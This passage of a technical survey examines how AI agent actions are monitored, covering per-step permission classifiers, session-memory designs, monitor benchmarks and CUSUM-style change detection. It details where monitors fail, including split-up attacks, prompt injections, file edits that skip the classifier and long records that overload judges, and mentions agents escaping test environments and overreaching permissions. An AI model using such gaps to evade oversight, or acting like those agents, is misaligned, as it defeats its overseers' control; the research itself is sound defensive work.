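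Outside testing with harder cases gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted target, risk or extent of the effects was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. One reason was that 36.8% of all state-changing actions never reached the classifier, because the agent had edited files in the project instead of running a command. Among the 160 actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The paper attributes the gap from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload. Ordinary traffic contains fewer unclear requests, but the turn from investigation to attack may well happen during an unclear one.

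### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. It must ask for approval to do anything else. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests to a separate Codex agent instead of the user. The reviewer originally ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

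According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript. The transcript excludes the agent's hidden reasoning and typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It therefore has better evidence than Claude Code's classifier about where a password came from, but it is also more exposed to planted text and to the agent's own account of events. OpenAI's red-teamers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

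Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reviewer's workload with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. If the users were always right, about 0.9% of reviewed actions would be false positives. However, users approve nearly everything, as Anthropic's testers did, so their approval is weak evidence that an action was harmless.

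The recall figures come from test sets that are at least partly synthetic, because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the set also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say it allowed most of the missed cases because they were not serious enough. On the hard part of a benchmark called MonitoringBench, recall was 96.1% per session, which counts an attack as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in the session. This figure doesn't measure when in the session the reviewer would catch the attack.

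Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to compare Codex's Auto-review directly with Claude's auto mode. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against Codex with Auto-review and in none against three Claude models with auto mode. But Anthropic reports that attacks on its latest models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts with no permission checks, so the models account for nearly all of the Claude result. The Codex figures are more informative about monitoring. With full access and no reviewer, attacks on the same OpenAI model succeeded in 19.03% of attempts, so the sandbox and reviewer together removed about 70% of the successful attacks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards.

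### What a single step can show

The best argument for per-step monitoring is that many attacks contain at least one step that is incriminating by itself. In one example Anthropic gives from its own staff's sessions, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, an agent asked to arrange read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control. To detect either problem, a monitor needs the request and the command, but not hundreds of earlier steps.

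A per-step monitor can also act in time to prevent harm. An offline monitor that reads the whole session may judge more accurately, but it runs too late to stop data from leaving the company. And because the per-step monitor judges actions, it can catch a command that breaks a rule even when the agent's reasoning hides its purpose.

The approach fails when judging a step requires context from elsewhere in the session. In the payment example, the login at step 501 is an intrusion because the agent used a password from a configuration file. If the engineer had given the agent a password for the second system, the login would be routine, even though the command could be exactly the same.

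Auto mode's classifier would receive neither the file nor the step in which the agent read it. It could still block the login, because the engineer never mentioned that system and the classifier by default treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised. But some projects keep passwords in files so that the agent can use them, and auto mode normally allows this when the credential goes to its matching service. Anthropic accepts losing information about origins in order to keep planted text away from the classifier. The Codex reviewer could trace the password if the compact transcript still contained the step where it appeared.

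A user's limits on an agent can get lost in the same way. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier enforces this by rereading the conversation at each check. But in a long session, the software may compress the conversation to save space, and Anthropic warns that the limit can disappear with the message that stated it.

Better evidence would solve much of this. Jing and colleagues gave monitors the same operation under four sets of permissions, two lawful and two forbidden, so the action alone could not show whether it was permitted. Qwen3Guard, a guard model for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. Two models that received and applied the written policy, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 operations correctly. A model can therefore judge one step correctly when given the relevant permission and its limits. During a live session, nobody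 has collected that information, and the user may never have stated the limits. In most of auto mode's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

If the monitor lets the login through, the ordinary-looking steps that follow give it little further help.

### When one flag ends the session

The strictest response is to stop everything at the first flag. Anthropic adopted this rule for its internal cybersecurity evaluations after its models reached real systems from test environments in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape or aggressively probe the environment. A flag blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The rule makes sense for these evaluations because Anthropic can restart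 a stopped one, whereas a real escape may harm outsiders.

The single-flag rule disrupts ordinary work more as sessions get longer, because each harmless step is another chance of a false alarm and a later alarm destroys more work. In the invented payment example, a monitor that flags 2% of harmless steps would on average stop the session after about 50 steps, long before the turn. Real monitors do better, but not well enough for the rule to be practical. Vorwerck reports that at one company using auto mode, roughly 10% of session transcripts contained a denial. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, but a single-flag rule would have ended all of those sessions.

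Both deployed products therefore refuse the action, give the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, and let it continue. A mistaken refusal then usually leads to one retry. To stop an agent that repeatedly attempts blocked actions, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews, counting only the work on the current user message. When Claude Code has no user to ask, Anthropic originally ended the process at the limit, but according to the current documentation, the agent keeps working without the blocked action.

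These counters give a per-step monitor a crude memory. Suppose Claude Code's limits applied to the payment session and every step went to the simple monitor. The monitor would raise about ten false flags before the turn. It would then flag one attack step in five, so it would take about 50 attack steps to reach the limit of twenty flags. The session would pause near step 550, unless three flags in a row paused it sooner. A harmless session of 1,000 steps would also reach twenty flags, because the counter doesn't adjust for the number of steps.

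## Reading each step in the light of the session

A session-level monitor needs some form of memory to connect the login at step 501 of the payment investigation with the source of the password, which may be hundreds of steps earlier. A count of blocked actions isn't enough, because it doesn't record what the agent found or was allowed to do.

### Four kinds of memory

The most direct method is to give the judge the whole prefix again at every step, so at step 502 it rereads the previous 501 steps along with the new one. If each step adds n tokens, the judge reads n × T(T + 1)/2 tokens over a session of T steps, so doubling the session's length roughly quadruples the total. Software can reuse the model's stored computation for the unchanged part, which avoids much of the repeated computation, but the whole prefix still has to fit into the model's input.

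A sliding window contains only the current step and the last few before it. Total computation then grows in proportion to the length of the session, but steps from before the window are left out.

With a running summary, a language model rewrites a short note after each step, using the previous note and the new step. The judge reads the note and the pending action. It can still see a fact from much earlier in the session if the model wrote the fact down when it first appeared and kept it through every later rewrite.

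A learned state replaces the text with a list of numbers. A small network updates the list at each step and calculates a risk score from it. This is cheap, but nobody can read the numbers to find out why the score rose. (CUSUM, a change detector that adds up the evidence from each step, is simpler still, since its memory is a single number.)

The table compares the four approaches for the payment session. The figures are illustrative and assume that each step adds 1,000 tokens, the summary is also 1,000 tokens long, and the learned state needs each step only once.

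| Memory | What the judge has at step 501 | Tokens read over 600 steps | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prefix | Steps 1 to 501 | 180 million | Nothing, though the judge may overlook it |
| Window of five earlier steps | Steps 496 to 501 | 3.6 million | A password found before step 496 |
| Running summary | The summary and the login | 2.4 million, plus 0.6 million written | Whatever the summarising model left out |
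| Learned state | A list of numbers | 0.6 million | Detail, and any readable reason for the score |

### Judging the accumulated requests

Memory is most obviously useful against someone who splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 such tasks covering agent work, question answering and image generation, each with a version split into benign-looking parts. The split attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against OpenAI's GPT-4o.

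Their monitor is a small language model with carefully written instructions. It judges each new request together with all the earlier ones. The best version reached a defence success rate of 93%, ahead of the guard model Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and latency by 50%. It remained robust when the researchers mixed random harmless tasks into the attacks. Chen and colleagues call the defence "surprisingly easy", which seems fair for this kind of attack. However, all the parts of an attack must pass through one monitor, so if they arrive from several accounts, the provider needs a monitor that links those accounts.

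A model can outperform others for reasons other than seeing the accumulated requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) provides a more direct comparison with judging each message alone. Its first group of sessions uses 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks from DecomposedHarm, typically with seven requests each. Google's Gemma 4 model wrote the agent's replies and the tool results. A second group contains prompt injections based on recorded runs from AgentDojo, an existing test set. The harmless sessions in this group also contain planted instructions, but the agent refuses to follow them.

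The table gives recall per session, with Gemma 4 also acting as the monitor. For each monitor, Pramod and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless sessions.

| What the monitor reads | What it scores | Split attacks caught | Injection attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole prefix | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 99.7% |
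| The whole prefix | The intent of all the tasks together | 95.6% | No usable threshold |
| Quotations that a first model call takes from the prefix | The quotations | 93.2% | 99.5% |

The first two monitors both score the agent's action and differ mainly in what they read, so the gain of about 16 points on split attacks and 18 on injections comes from memory. Reading selected quotations worked nearly as well as reading everything, but it takes two model calls per agent message.

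The monitor that scored overall intent did well on split attacks but failed on injections. Even at its best threshold, it flagged 63% of the harmless injection sessions. This is probably because planted text looks equally malicious whether or not the agent obeys it, so a monitor that scores the content of the conversation cannot tell the two cases apart. One of Chen and colleagues' own prompts had the same weakness in this test. It ranked a harmful session above a harmless one 94.5% of the time for split attacks but 51.1% of the time for injections, where guessing would give 50%. A monitor therefore needs to use its memory of the session to judge what the agent is doing now.

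The surrounding content influences even monitors that score actions. Pramod and colleagues built sessions in which the agent refuses at the point where it would otherwise have first committed to something harmful. On most of the models they tried, monitors that scored actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these sessions. Recall also counts alarms that come too soon as successes. The monitor of overall intent caught 95.6% of split attacks, but its first alarm fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal in at most 16.6% of them. Most of its other first alarms came before that commitment.

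### What to keep and what to drop

Giving a judge a few earlier steps can work better than giving it the full record. *StepShield* (2026) varied how many earlier steps a language-model judge received. Recall was 58% with the current step alone, 62% with five earlier steps and 60% with the entire history. Latency rose from 510 to 850 milliseconds when the judge received the entire history. The differences in recall are small, and the sessions had at most 20 steps, so five steps could cover a large part of a session. In the payment investigation, the same window would cover only 1% of the steps before the login.

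Some designs add a structured record to the window to keep older facts. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) trains small models to check the actions of agents that operate phone apps. The monitor receives the user's request, the current screen, the pending action, up to three earlier steps and a running record. One part of the record lists what the agent is authorised to do, including details the agent has looked up on the user's behalf. Another lists instructions that came from screen content and actions that conflict with the authorisation. A third lists the operations the agent has completed, so that the monitor can detect when the agent repeats a payment the user authorised only once.

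In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent making a money transfer reads the recipient's number in a chat app at step 2 but selects a different recipient at step 6. By the time the agent confirms the transfer at step 9, the chat has dropped out of the window, but the correct number is still in the record. This closely resembles the payment case, in which the monitor must compare a login with where the password came from.

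They trained versions of the same two-billion-parameter model with different forms of memory, on the same kind of data:

| Memory besides the short window | Violations stopped | Harmless sessions blocked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Full structured record | 82.8% | 20.5% |
| Free-form summary instead of the authorisation lists | 77.6% | 23.8% |
| Completed operations only | 73.1% | 31.9% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.7% |

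The record of authorisation accounts for most of the gain. In 35 pairs of cases, the agent takes the same action with and without permission. The monitor with the full record judged both cases correctly in 22 pairs, compared with seven for the monitor with no record. The free-form summary did worse than the structured record, though it was 60% longer. A summary may mention an address without noting whether it came from the user or from an advertisement, information the judge needs.

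The absolute error rates are still high, and most users would not tolerate a monitor that blocks one harmless session in five. Good memory does not make up for a weak judge model. On the same test, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much larger model with fuller instructions, stopped 95.5% of violations and blocked 7.6% of harmless sessions.

A running summary can also be the judge's only record of earlier steps. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ShadowMem, which appears as MAGE in some other papers. Before each action, one small model, Qwen3-4B, updates a security summary from the previous step and then judges the pending action using only that summary. In one example, the agent finds a confidential strategy document, looks up an outside contact and prepares to email them the document. The model records in the summary first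 that the document is confidential and then that the contact is external. It allows both searches and blocks the email.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on chains of tool calls that look innocent one at a time. Without training, the version with a summary blocked everything, including every harmless task. After training, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time and the agent completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. A trained judge that read the raw record instead of a summary let 16.7% of attacks and 77.8% of harmless tasks succeed. It also used 12,900 extra tokens per task, while the version with the summary used 7,000. Only 18 harmless tasks remained after the researchers set aside the training data, so the gap between 94.4% and 77.8% is three tasks.

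Removing known attack patterns from the instructions for the summary raised the attack success rate from 8.3% to 20.8%. Removing the user's intent mainly hurt legitimate work, with the agent completing 83.3% of harmless tasks. A good summary therefore needs to include both a reason for suspicion and what the user wanted.

The training method would be hard to extend to much longer sessions. The summarising model has to decide what to write down before anyone knows what will matter, so Wang and colleagues reward an update at step t for every correct judgement from then on, multiplying the reward for a judgement at step k by γ^(k−t). Their default γ is 0.25, so a judgement five steps later counts for only about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. When they raised γ to 0.99, which gives distant judgements almost full weight, training became less stable and attacks succeeded 16.7% of the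 time. Their attacks took 3.4 steps on average and 24 at most. If the agent found the password at step 40 and used it at step 501, this training would give the model almost no reward for having noted it.

### Compressing the session into numbers

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by waiting for the session to end. (Another 2026 monitor, a loop of triage, inspection and judgement, is also called TRACE.) Hong and colleagues' compressor, a language model, processes the whole session followed by 16 trained placeholder tokens. Its activations at those 16 positions form a compact numerical summary. A second model, the reader, receives the full session and this summary, and a linear classifier turns the reader's last activation into a probability that the session is unsafe.

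With Qwen3-8B as the base model, TRACE classified 91.6% of sessions correctly on the test set ASSEBench, compared with 83.1% for Wang and colleagues' summary method. On two other test sets it led by about one point, less than the summary method's own variation between training runs. The methods differed more in longer contexts. When Hong and colleagues lengthened the context in stages to more than 8,000 words, the benchmark's safety rate fell from about 79% to 76% with TRACE and from about 78% to 55% with the running summary.

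Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. A running summary has to select evidence as it arrives, whereas their compressor selects it after seeing how the whole session fits together. This is an advantage for offline review. But a live monitor at step 501 has only the session so far, and would have to run both models on all of it again at every step, which brings back the extra computation of re-reading. Hong and colleagues leave to future work a version that updates during the session.

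The test of whether the compressed summary matters is also hard to interpret. Without the summary, accuracy on a third test set, R-Judge, fell from 93.4% to 47.9%. But the reader's language model is frozen and nearly all the trained parameters are in the compressor, so removing the compressor removes most of the training as well as the memory.

*TRACES*, by a different group (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), does update at every step. It runs the agent's record through a separate observer model and takes the observer's internal activations at each of the agent's actions. It then compares these activations with eight learned patterns, each standing for a recurring way of working. When the researchers inspected the patterns afterwards, they found that one responds when tools return irrelevant pages and the agent carries on regardless.

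The comparison gives a list of numbers, xₜ, for step t. A small recurrent network then combines xₜ and the change since the previous step with everything it has carried forward:

rₜ = GRU(rₜ₋₁, [xₜ, xₜ − xₜ₋₁]), and qₜ = σ(φ(rₜ)).

Here rₜ is the learned state, and GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a standard network whose gates set how much of the old state to keep. The function φ turns the state into a single score, and σ maps that score to a value between 0 and 1. The result, qₜ, estimates the probability that the whole session will turn out to be unsafe.

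Li and colleagues had labels only for whole sessions, so they trained the monitor to keep its risk estimate low throughout safe sessions and raise it gradually in unsafe ones. A prefix of length t in an unsafe session of length T gets the weight max(0, (t/T − ρ)/(1 − ρ))^γ, where ρ sets when the label starts to count and γ sets how sharply its influence grows.

The TRACES paper measures early discrimination by showing each monitor the first 20, 40, 60 and 80% of every session and calculating how often it ranks an unsafe session above a safe one. On the test set ATBench, TRACES averaged 82.2% and the best competing monitor 62.9%. Replacing the recurrent state with a version that scored steps separately and combined the highest scores reduced recall on complete sessions from 91.9% to 61.6%. It also reduced the share of unsafe sessions flagged before the last step from 41.4% to 23.2%, but 95.8%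 of the early alarms were correct, compared with 75.9% with the recurrent state. Early ranking barely changed on ATBench (77.9% with the state, 76.1% without) but differed by 15 points on another test set. The recurrent state clearly helps the monitor find more unsafe sessions, but part of that gain comes from raising more alarms.

TRACES also predicts a session's eventual outcome rather than detecting whether the session has already turned. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) has a similar target, with models predicting misconduct from prefixes that contain no overt wrongdoing. By this standard, a false alarm at step 300 of the payment example would count as early detection. The sessions are also short, averaging about nine steps on ATBench and five or six on the others.

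*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) presents TACIT, a system that passes the complete session through an ordinary language model once and applies linear probes to its activations. TACIT uses no recurrent network, because the model's attention mechanism has already combined information from the whole session. The basic version calculates σ(u · x + c), where x is the standardised activation at one layer, and u and c are fitted to labelled sessions.

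Before building it, Jiao and Anderson tested whether guard models contain information that is missing from their verdicts. They used pairs of sessions with identical messages and actions that differed only in the tool's description, which made one session unsafe. The guards' scores ranked the pairs no better than chance, but a direction in their activations ranked up to 94% of them correctly. In general-purpose models, such a direction ranked up to 98% correctly. At least for this kind of error, the guards' activations encoded the relation between an action and its context, but their verdicts did not reflect it.

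The results on complete sessions were strong as long as the training data came from the same test sets. Jiao and Anderson score monitors by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives safe and unsafe sessions equal weight:

| Monitor (four-billion-parameter models) | Trained on part of all six test sets | Tested on a set left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
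| Probe combining several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| AgentDoG, the best competing guard | 62.3 | 61.1 |

AgentDoG is the same released model in both columns and its score hardly changes, so harder test sessions alone don't explain why the probes lose about 20 points. The probes lose them because much of what they learned was specific to each test set. This may include writing style and labelling, since each set has its own rules for what counts as unsafe. On unfamiliar data, the best probe leads AgentDoG by only 4.6 points. A company whose agents do different work should expect results closer to the right-hand column.

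The evidence for the speed advantage is stronger. TACIT takes 40 milliseconds per session, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for the guard model Qwen3Guard, because a probe doesn't need to generate text. This speed makes repeated checks during a session practical, though Jiao and Anderson trained and scored the probes on complete sessions.

### When a long record breaks the judge

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, found that a longer record can make a judge perform worse. They started with harmless sessions of one task from SHADE-Arena, a collection of test tasks for agents. In this task, the agent looks through a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. They lengthened the sessions with extra email and file searches, some to more than 50,000 tokens, and inserted a violation at the beginning, middle or end.

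Each malicious session contained one of four kinds of violation. In the first, the agent pays an address that differs by one letter from the authorised one. In the second, it pays someone for a role that a file assigns to somebody else. In the third, it splits a large forbidden transfer into several small ones, and in the fourth, it spends money from a budget category that the user has ruled out. Every malicious session had a matching session without the violation. There were 20 sessions for each combination of length and position.

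Yang and colleagues had seven Claude models rate complete sessions for suspicion from 1 to 5, using instructions modelled on SHADE-Arena's standard monitor. They measured the *suspicion gap*, the average score of the malicious sessions minus that of their harmless twins. A useful monitor has a large positive gap. Beyond about 30,000 tokens, standard monitors could rate the harmless sessions as more suspicious than the malicious ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because no cut-off separates two groups with the same scores.

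Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to overload, saying that when a model cannot keep track of the facts over a long record, it defaults to high suspicion or refuses to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused every request to assess a split-transfer session below 40,000 tokens and most requests to assess longer ones, apparently because it mistook them for requests to help with money laundering.

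Their remedy uses two model calls. The first reads the whole session under neutral instructions and extracts the relevant facts, such as the authorised recipients and the actual payments, into a ledger. The second receives only this ledger and checks it against the rules. With the ledger, Sonnet 4.5 kept a gap above 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, even in the longest sessions. The improvement was smaller for split transfers because the neutral wording sometimes hid what was wrong with them. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the harder tasks.

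The comparison favours the ledger in two ways. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, so the first call had instructions on what sort of facts to look for, while the standard monitor had to find an unspecified problem. The standard monitor's instructions also stated that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious, which is poorly suited to a test about unauthorised payments and may partly explain why it did poorly on some violations at every length. The ledger doesn't reduce the work of the first reading, since the extracting call still reads the whole session.

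For three of the four violations, padding sessions beyond 30,000 tokens also sharply changed their mix and order of tools, so a monitor might be reacting to odd behaviour instead of length. The split-transfer sessions stayed close to the originals at every length, yet the gap collapsed there as well. This supports the explanation by length, though only for one kind of violation in one banking task.

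Models also differ in how well they monitor long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 messages. When the monitors had enough evidence to decide, two that were almost perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict this drop. An average over the models would have shown a gentle decline that matched none of them. Anyone deploying a session-level monitor therefore has to test that model at the session lengths it will monitor.

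### Memory compared with single-step judgement

The most informative experiments change the monitor's memory while keeping the model and the question fixed. Pramod and colleagues' two monitors of the agent's action come close to this, as do Zhang and colleagues' versions of the same phone monitor. In both, memory improved detection without raising the rate of false alarms on harmless sessions. This is good evidence that per-step monitors miss attacks when the decisive evidence came earlier. But the results from StepShield and the banking task are evidence against having a monitor read as much as possible. Judging the current action with the support of a record of what the user had authorised helped most consistently.

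The choice of thresholds makes some of the other comparisons less certain. Li and colleagues' recurrent state detected more unsafe sessions than the simpler version, but its early alarms were less accurate, so a lower threshold on the simpler version might have reduced the difference in detection. Pramod and colleagues held every monitor to the same limit on false alarms, but chose the thresholds on the sessions used for the evaluation. When they instead set the thresholds beforehand on other sessions, the share of split attacks with a well-timed first alarm fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

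The comparison is also unequal in compute, because a judge that re-reads the prefix processes far more text than one that sees a single message, and Pramod and colleagues did not give the single-message monitor a larger model to compensate. Wang and colleagues' result is useful here because their monitor with a summary used fewer tokens than the judge that read the raw record. A larger model alone did not solve the problem in their tests. Replacing Qwen3-4B with GPT-5-mini in an untrained judge of the raw record cut successful attacks from 62.5% to 37.5%, but it also cut completed harmless tasks from 79.2% to 50%.

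Nearly all the sessions are synthetic, and language models often labelled them too. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, a single model wrote every agent reply and tool result. Real logs contain repeated errors, abandoned attempts and unrelated output, which a memory has to discard while keeping any line that matters later. These tests also focus on hostile users and planted instructions, so they are less informative about an agent that oversteps while trying to finish a legitimate task.

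The largest difference between these experiments and the payment investigation is length. Most of the test sessions have fewer than 25 steps, and the longest in the banking task reach a little over 50,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, the payment session would exceed that length before step 60. A structured record could in principle preserve the password's origin from that point to step 501, through more than 400 updates, but none of these studies tested a memory over that many updates.

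## Sequential tests and change-point detection

The smallest memory a monitor can keep is a single number that rises after a suspicious step and falls after an ordinary one. It can be updated indefinitely and takes almost no compute. Statisticians have studied rules for updating such a number since the 1940s, originally for inspecting factory goods. For some of these rules, they can prove how long the rule will run on average before a false alarm and how quickly it will react to a real change. The proofs rely on assumptions that often don't hold for agent sessions.

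### What one flag is worth

In the payment example, the simple monitor flags 2% of steps before the turn and 20% from the turn on. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after the turn to its probability before it. A flag therefore counts ln(0.20/0.02), or about +2.30, and a step without a flag counts ln(0.80/0.98), or about −0.20. The likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add, and one flag outweighs eleven steps without one.

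Before the turn, the average step contributes 0.02 × 2.30 − 0.98 × 0.20, or about −0.153. After the turn, the average contribution, K, is about +0.298. K measures how fast evidence of an attack builds up, and most of the results below depend on it. The rates are invented, so every figure calculated from them is illustrative.

### Wald's test stops too early

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* chooses between two explanations of a series of observations and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Here it would choose between the whole session being harmless and its having been an attack since the first step. After each step, the monitor adds that step's log-likelihood ratio to a running sum. It declares an attack if the sum reaches ln(1/α), declares the session harmless if the sum falls to ln β, and otherwise waits for another step. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion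 Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) explains that the upper threshold keeps the chance of declaring an attack in a harmless session at or below α, and the lower one keeps the chance of declaring an attack harmless at or below β. If both are 5%, the thresholds are about +3.0 and −3.0.

This suits a planned attack that begins with the first request. If the sum rises by 0.298 a step, it would reach the upper threshold after about ten steps. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, provided the observations are independent.

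The payment session is harmless for 500 steps, and the test would clear it almost at once. Fifteen quiet steps bring the sum to −3.04, which is low enough to clear the session, and the first fifteen steps are all quiet about 74% of the time. The verdict would be correct at the time but useless once the session turns harmful at step 501.

Removing the lower threshold so the sum keeps running doesn't help, because the evidence from the long harmless stretch would outweigh the evidence of the attack. After 500 harmless steps the sum would be about −76, and it would need about 256 steps after the turn to return to zero. The attack lasts only 100 steps, so the session would end with the sum near −47.

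### Page's CUSUM

In 1954, E. S. Page proposed a sum that cannot store up such credit:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + l_t), starting from W_0 = 0.

Here l_t is the log-likelihood ratio of step t, and the monitor raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold h. Harmless steps can lower the sum only to zero, so 500 of them delay a later alarm no more than five would. Page was improving on Walter Shewhart's control charts. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that those charts evaluated each measurement alone and could be slow to detect small changes. A monitor that evaluates each agent step alone can be slow to detect them too.

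The threshold h controls the false alarm rate. Before the turn, the average likelihood ratio of a step is exactly 1, since 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 = 1. The running product of the ratios, which starts at 1, therefore has at most a 1 in e^h chance of ever reaching e^h. CUSUM restarts this product at 1 whenever its sum returns to zero. Each run between restarts takes at least one step, so the mean time to false alarm is at least e^h steps. Setting h to ln 10,000, or 9.21, guarantees a mean of at least 10,000 harmless steps before a false alarm. Four flags in a row reach that threshold, as do five flags with up to eleven quiet steps among them.

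The same reasoning limits the chance of a false alarm before the turn. Such an alarm occurs only if a game that began at one of the first 500 steps wins. Each game has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

Wald also showed that, for independent steps, the expected sum equals the average contribution of a step times the expected number of steps. After the turn, the sum rises by an average of K per step, so the expected delay before it reaches h is about h/K steps. In the example this is 9.21/0.298, or about 31 steps, which puts the alarm near step 531. The delay varies widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 steps, because a few early flags make a large difference.

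| Guaranteed mean time to false alarm | Threshold h | Approximate delay | Greatest chance of a false alarm in the first 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 6.91 | 23 steps | 50% |
| 10,000 steps | 9.21 | 31 steps | 5% |
| 100,000 steps | 11.51 | 39 steps | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 steps | 13.82 | 46 steps | 0.05% |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds only about eight steps of delay, a good trade-off that arises because the delay grows with the logarithm of the guarantee. The guarantee is also conservative. With exactly these flag rates, a direct calculation puts the mean time to false alarm at h = 9.21 well above 100,000 steps, partly because a flag usually carries the sum past the threshold instead of just to it. Anyone sure of the rates could lower h and shorten the delay by several steps.

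CUSUM also gives a rough estimate of when the session turned. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which uses CUSUM to find hostile text at the end of a prompt, estimates that the change began at the last reset to zero before the alarm. In the payment session, this estimate would often be a few steps late, because the sum usually stays at zero until the first flag after the turn, which takes five steps on average to appear. Responders should therefore begin their review some way before the last reset.

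### How close CUSUM comes to the best possible delay

Any rule can detect some changes quickly by luck, so proving a rule optimal requires a fair measure of delay. Gary Lorden's 1971 measure takes the worst case over every possible time of change and everything the monitor might have seen before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the sum is at zero. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, recounts how he built change detectors from one-sided tests, each starting at a different observation, and showed that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the best achievable as the required time between false alarms grows. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) summarizes George Moustakides's 1986 result that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure among all rules whose mean time to false alarm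 is at least a chosen number.

Both results assume that the observations are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the change and another after it, and that the change happens once and lasts. When these assumptions hold, combining the simple monitor's flags more cleverly would not cut the 31 steps by much. A large gain would require a more informative score.

The hidden Markov example shows how large that gain can be. The login at step 501 is 500 times as likely in an entry as in an investigation, so it alone would add ln 500, or 6.2. Further work on that system would add at least ln 20, or 3.0. The same CUSUM would reach 9.21 at step 502 instead of step 531.

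### Shiryaev's rule

CUSUM needs no opinion about how common attacks are. Albert Shiryaev's rule includes one, and in return it gives the probability that the session has already turned. It assumes that a session which has not yet turned does so at the next step with a fixed probability ρ. If p is the current probability of a turn, the calculation is the forward update of a hidden Markov model with only two states:

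p̃ = p + (1 − p)ρ

p′ = p̃L / (p̃L + 1 − p̃)

The likelihood ratio L of the new step is 10 for a flag and 0.816 for a quiet step. If ρ is 1 in 100,000 and p is 1%, a flag raises p to about 9% and a quiet step lowers it to about 0.8%.

The monitor raises an alarm when p reaches 1 − α, which keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. Veeravalli and Banerjee give Shiryaev's proof that, if the observations are independent and the assumed ρ is correct, this rule has the smallest average delay of any rule with the same false-alarm probability.

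In the payment session, an alarm at 95% would come between 40 and 50 steps after the turn. This is later than CUSUM's alarm because the rule starts with a very low prior probability of a turn, so reaching 95% takes more evidence. A tenfold error in ρ shifts the alarm by only about eight steps. The more serious effect is that an alarm at "95%" may be right far less often than that. A company that has seen almost no attacks has little basis for choosing ρ, so CUSUM is the safer default for raising the alarm.

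### E-processes and e-detectors

The fair game behind CUSUM still works if all we know about harmless work is that the chance of a flag at the next step never exceeds 2%, whatever has happened so far. Within that limit, flags can depend on earlier steps in any way. The stake still grows tenfold on a flag and shrinks to 0.816 of its value on a quiet step. The game is fair when the chance of a flag is 2%, and the player loses on average when it is lower. The 20% chance of a flag after the turn only sets the size of the bets.

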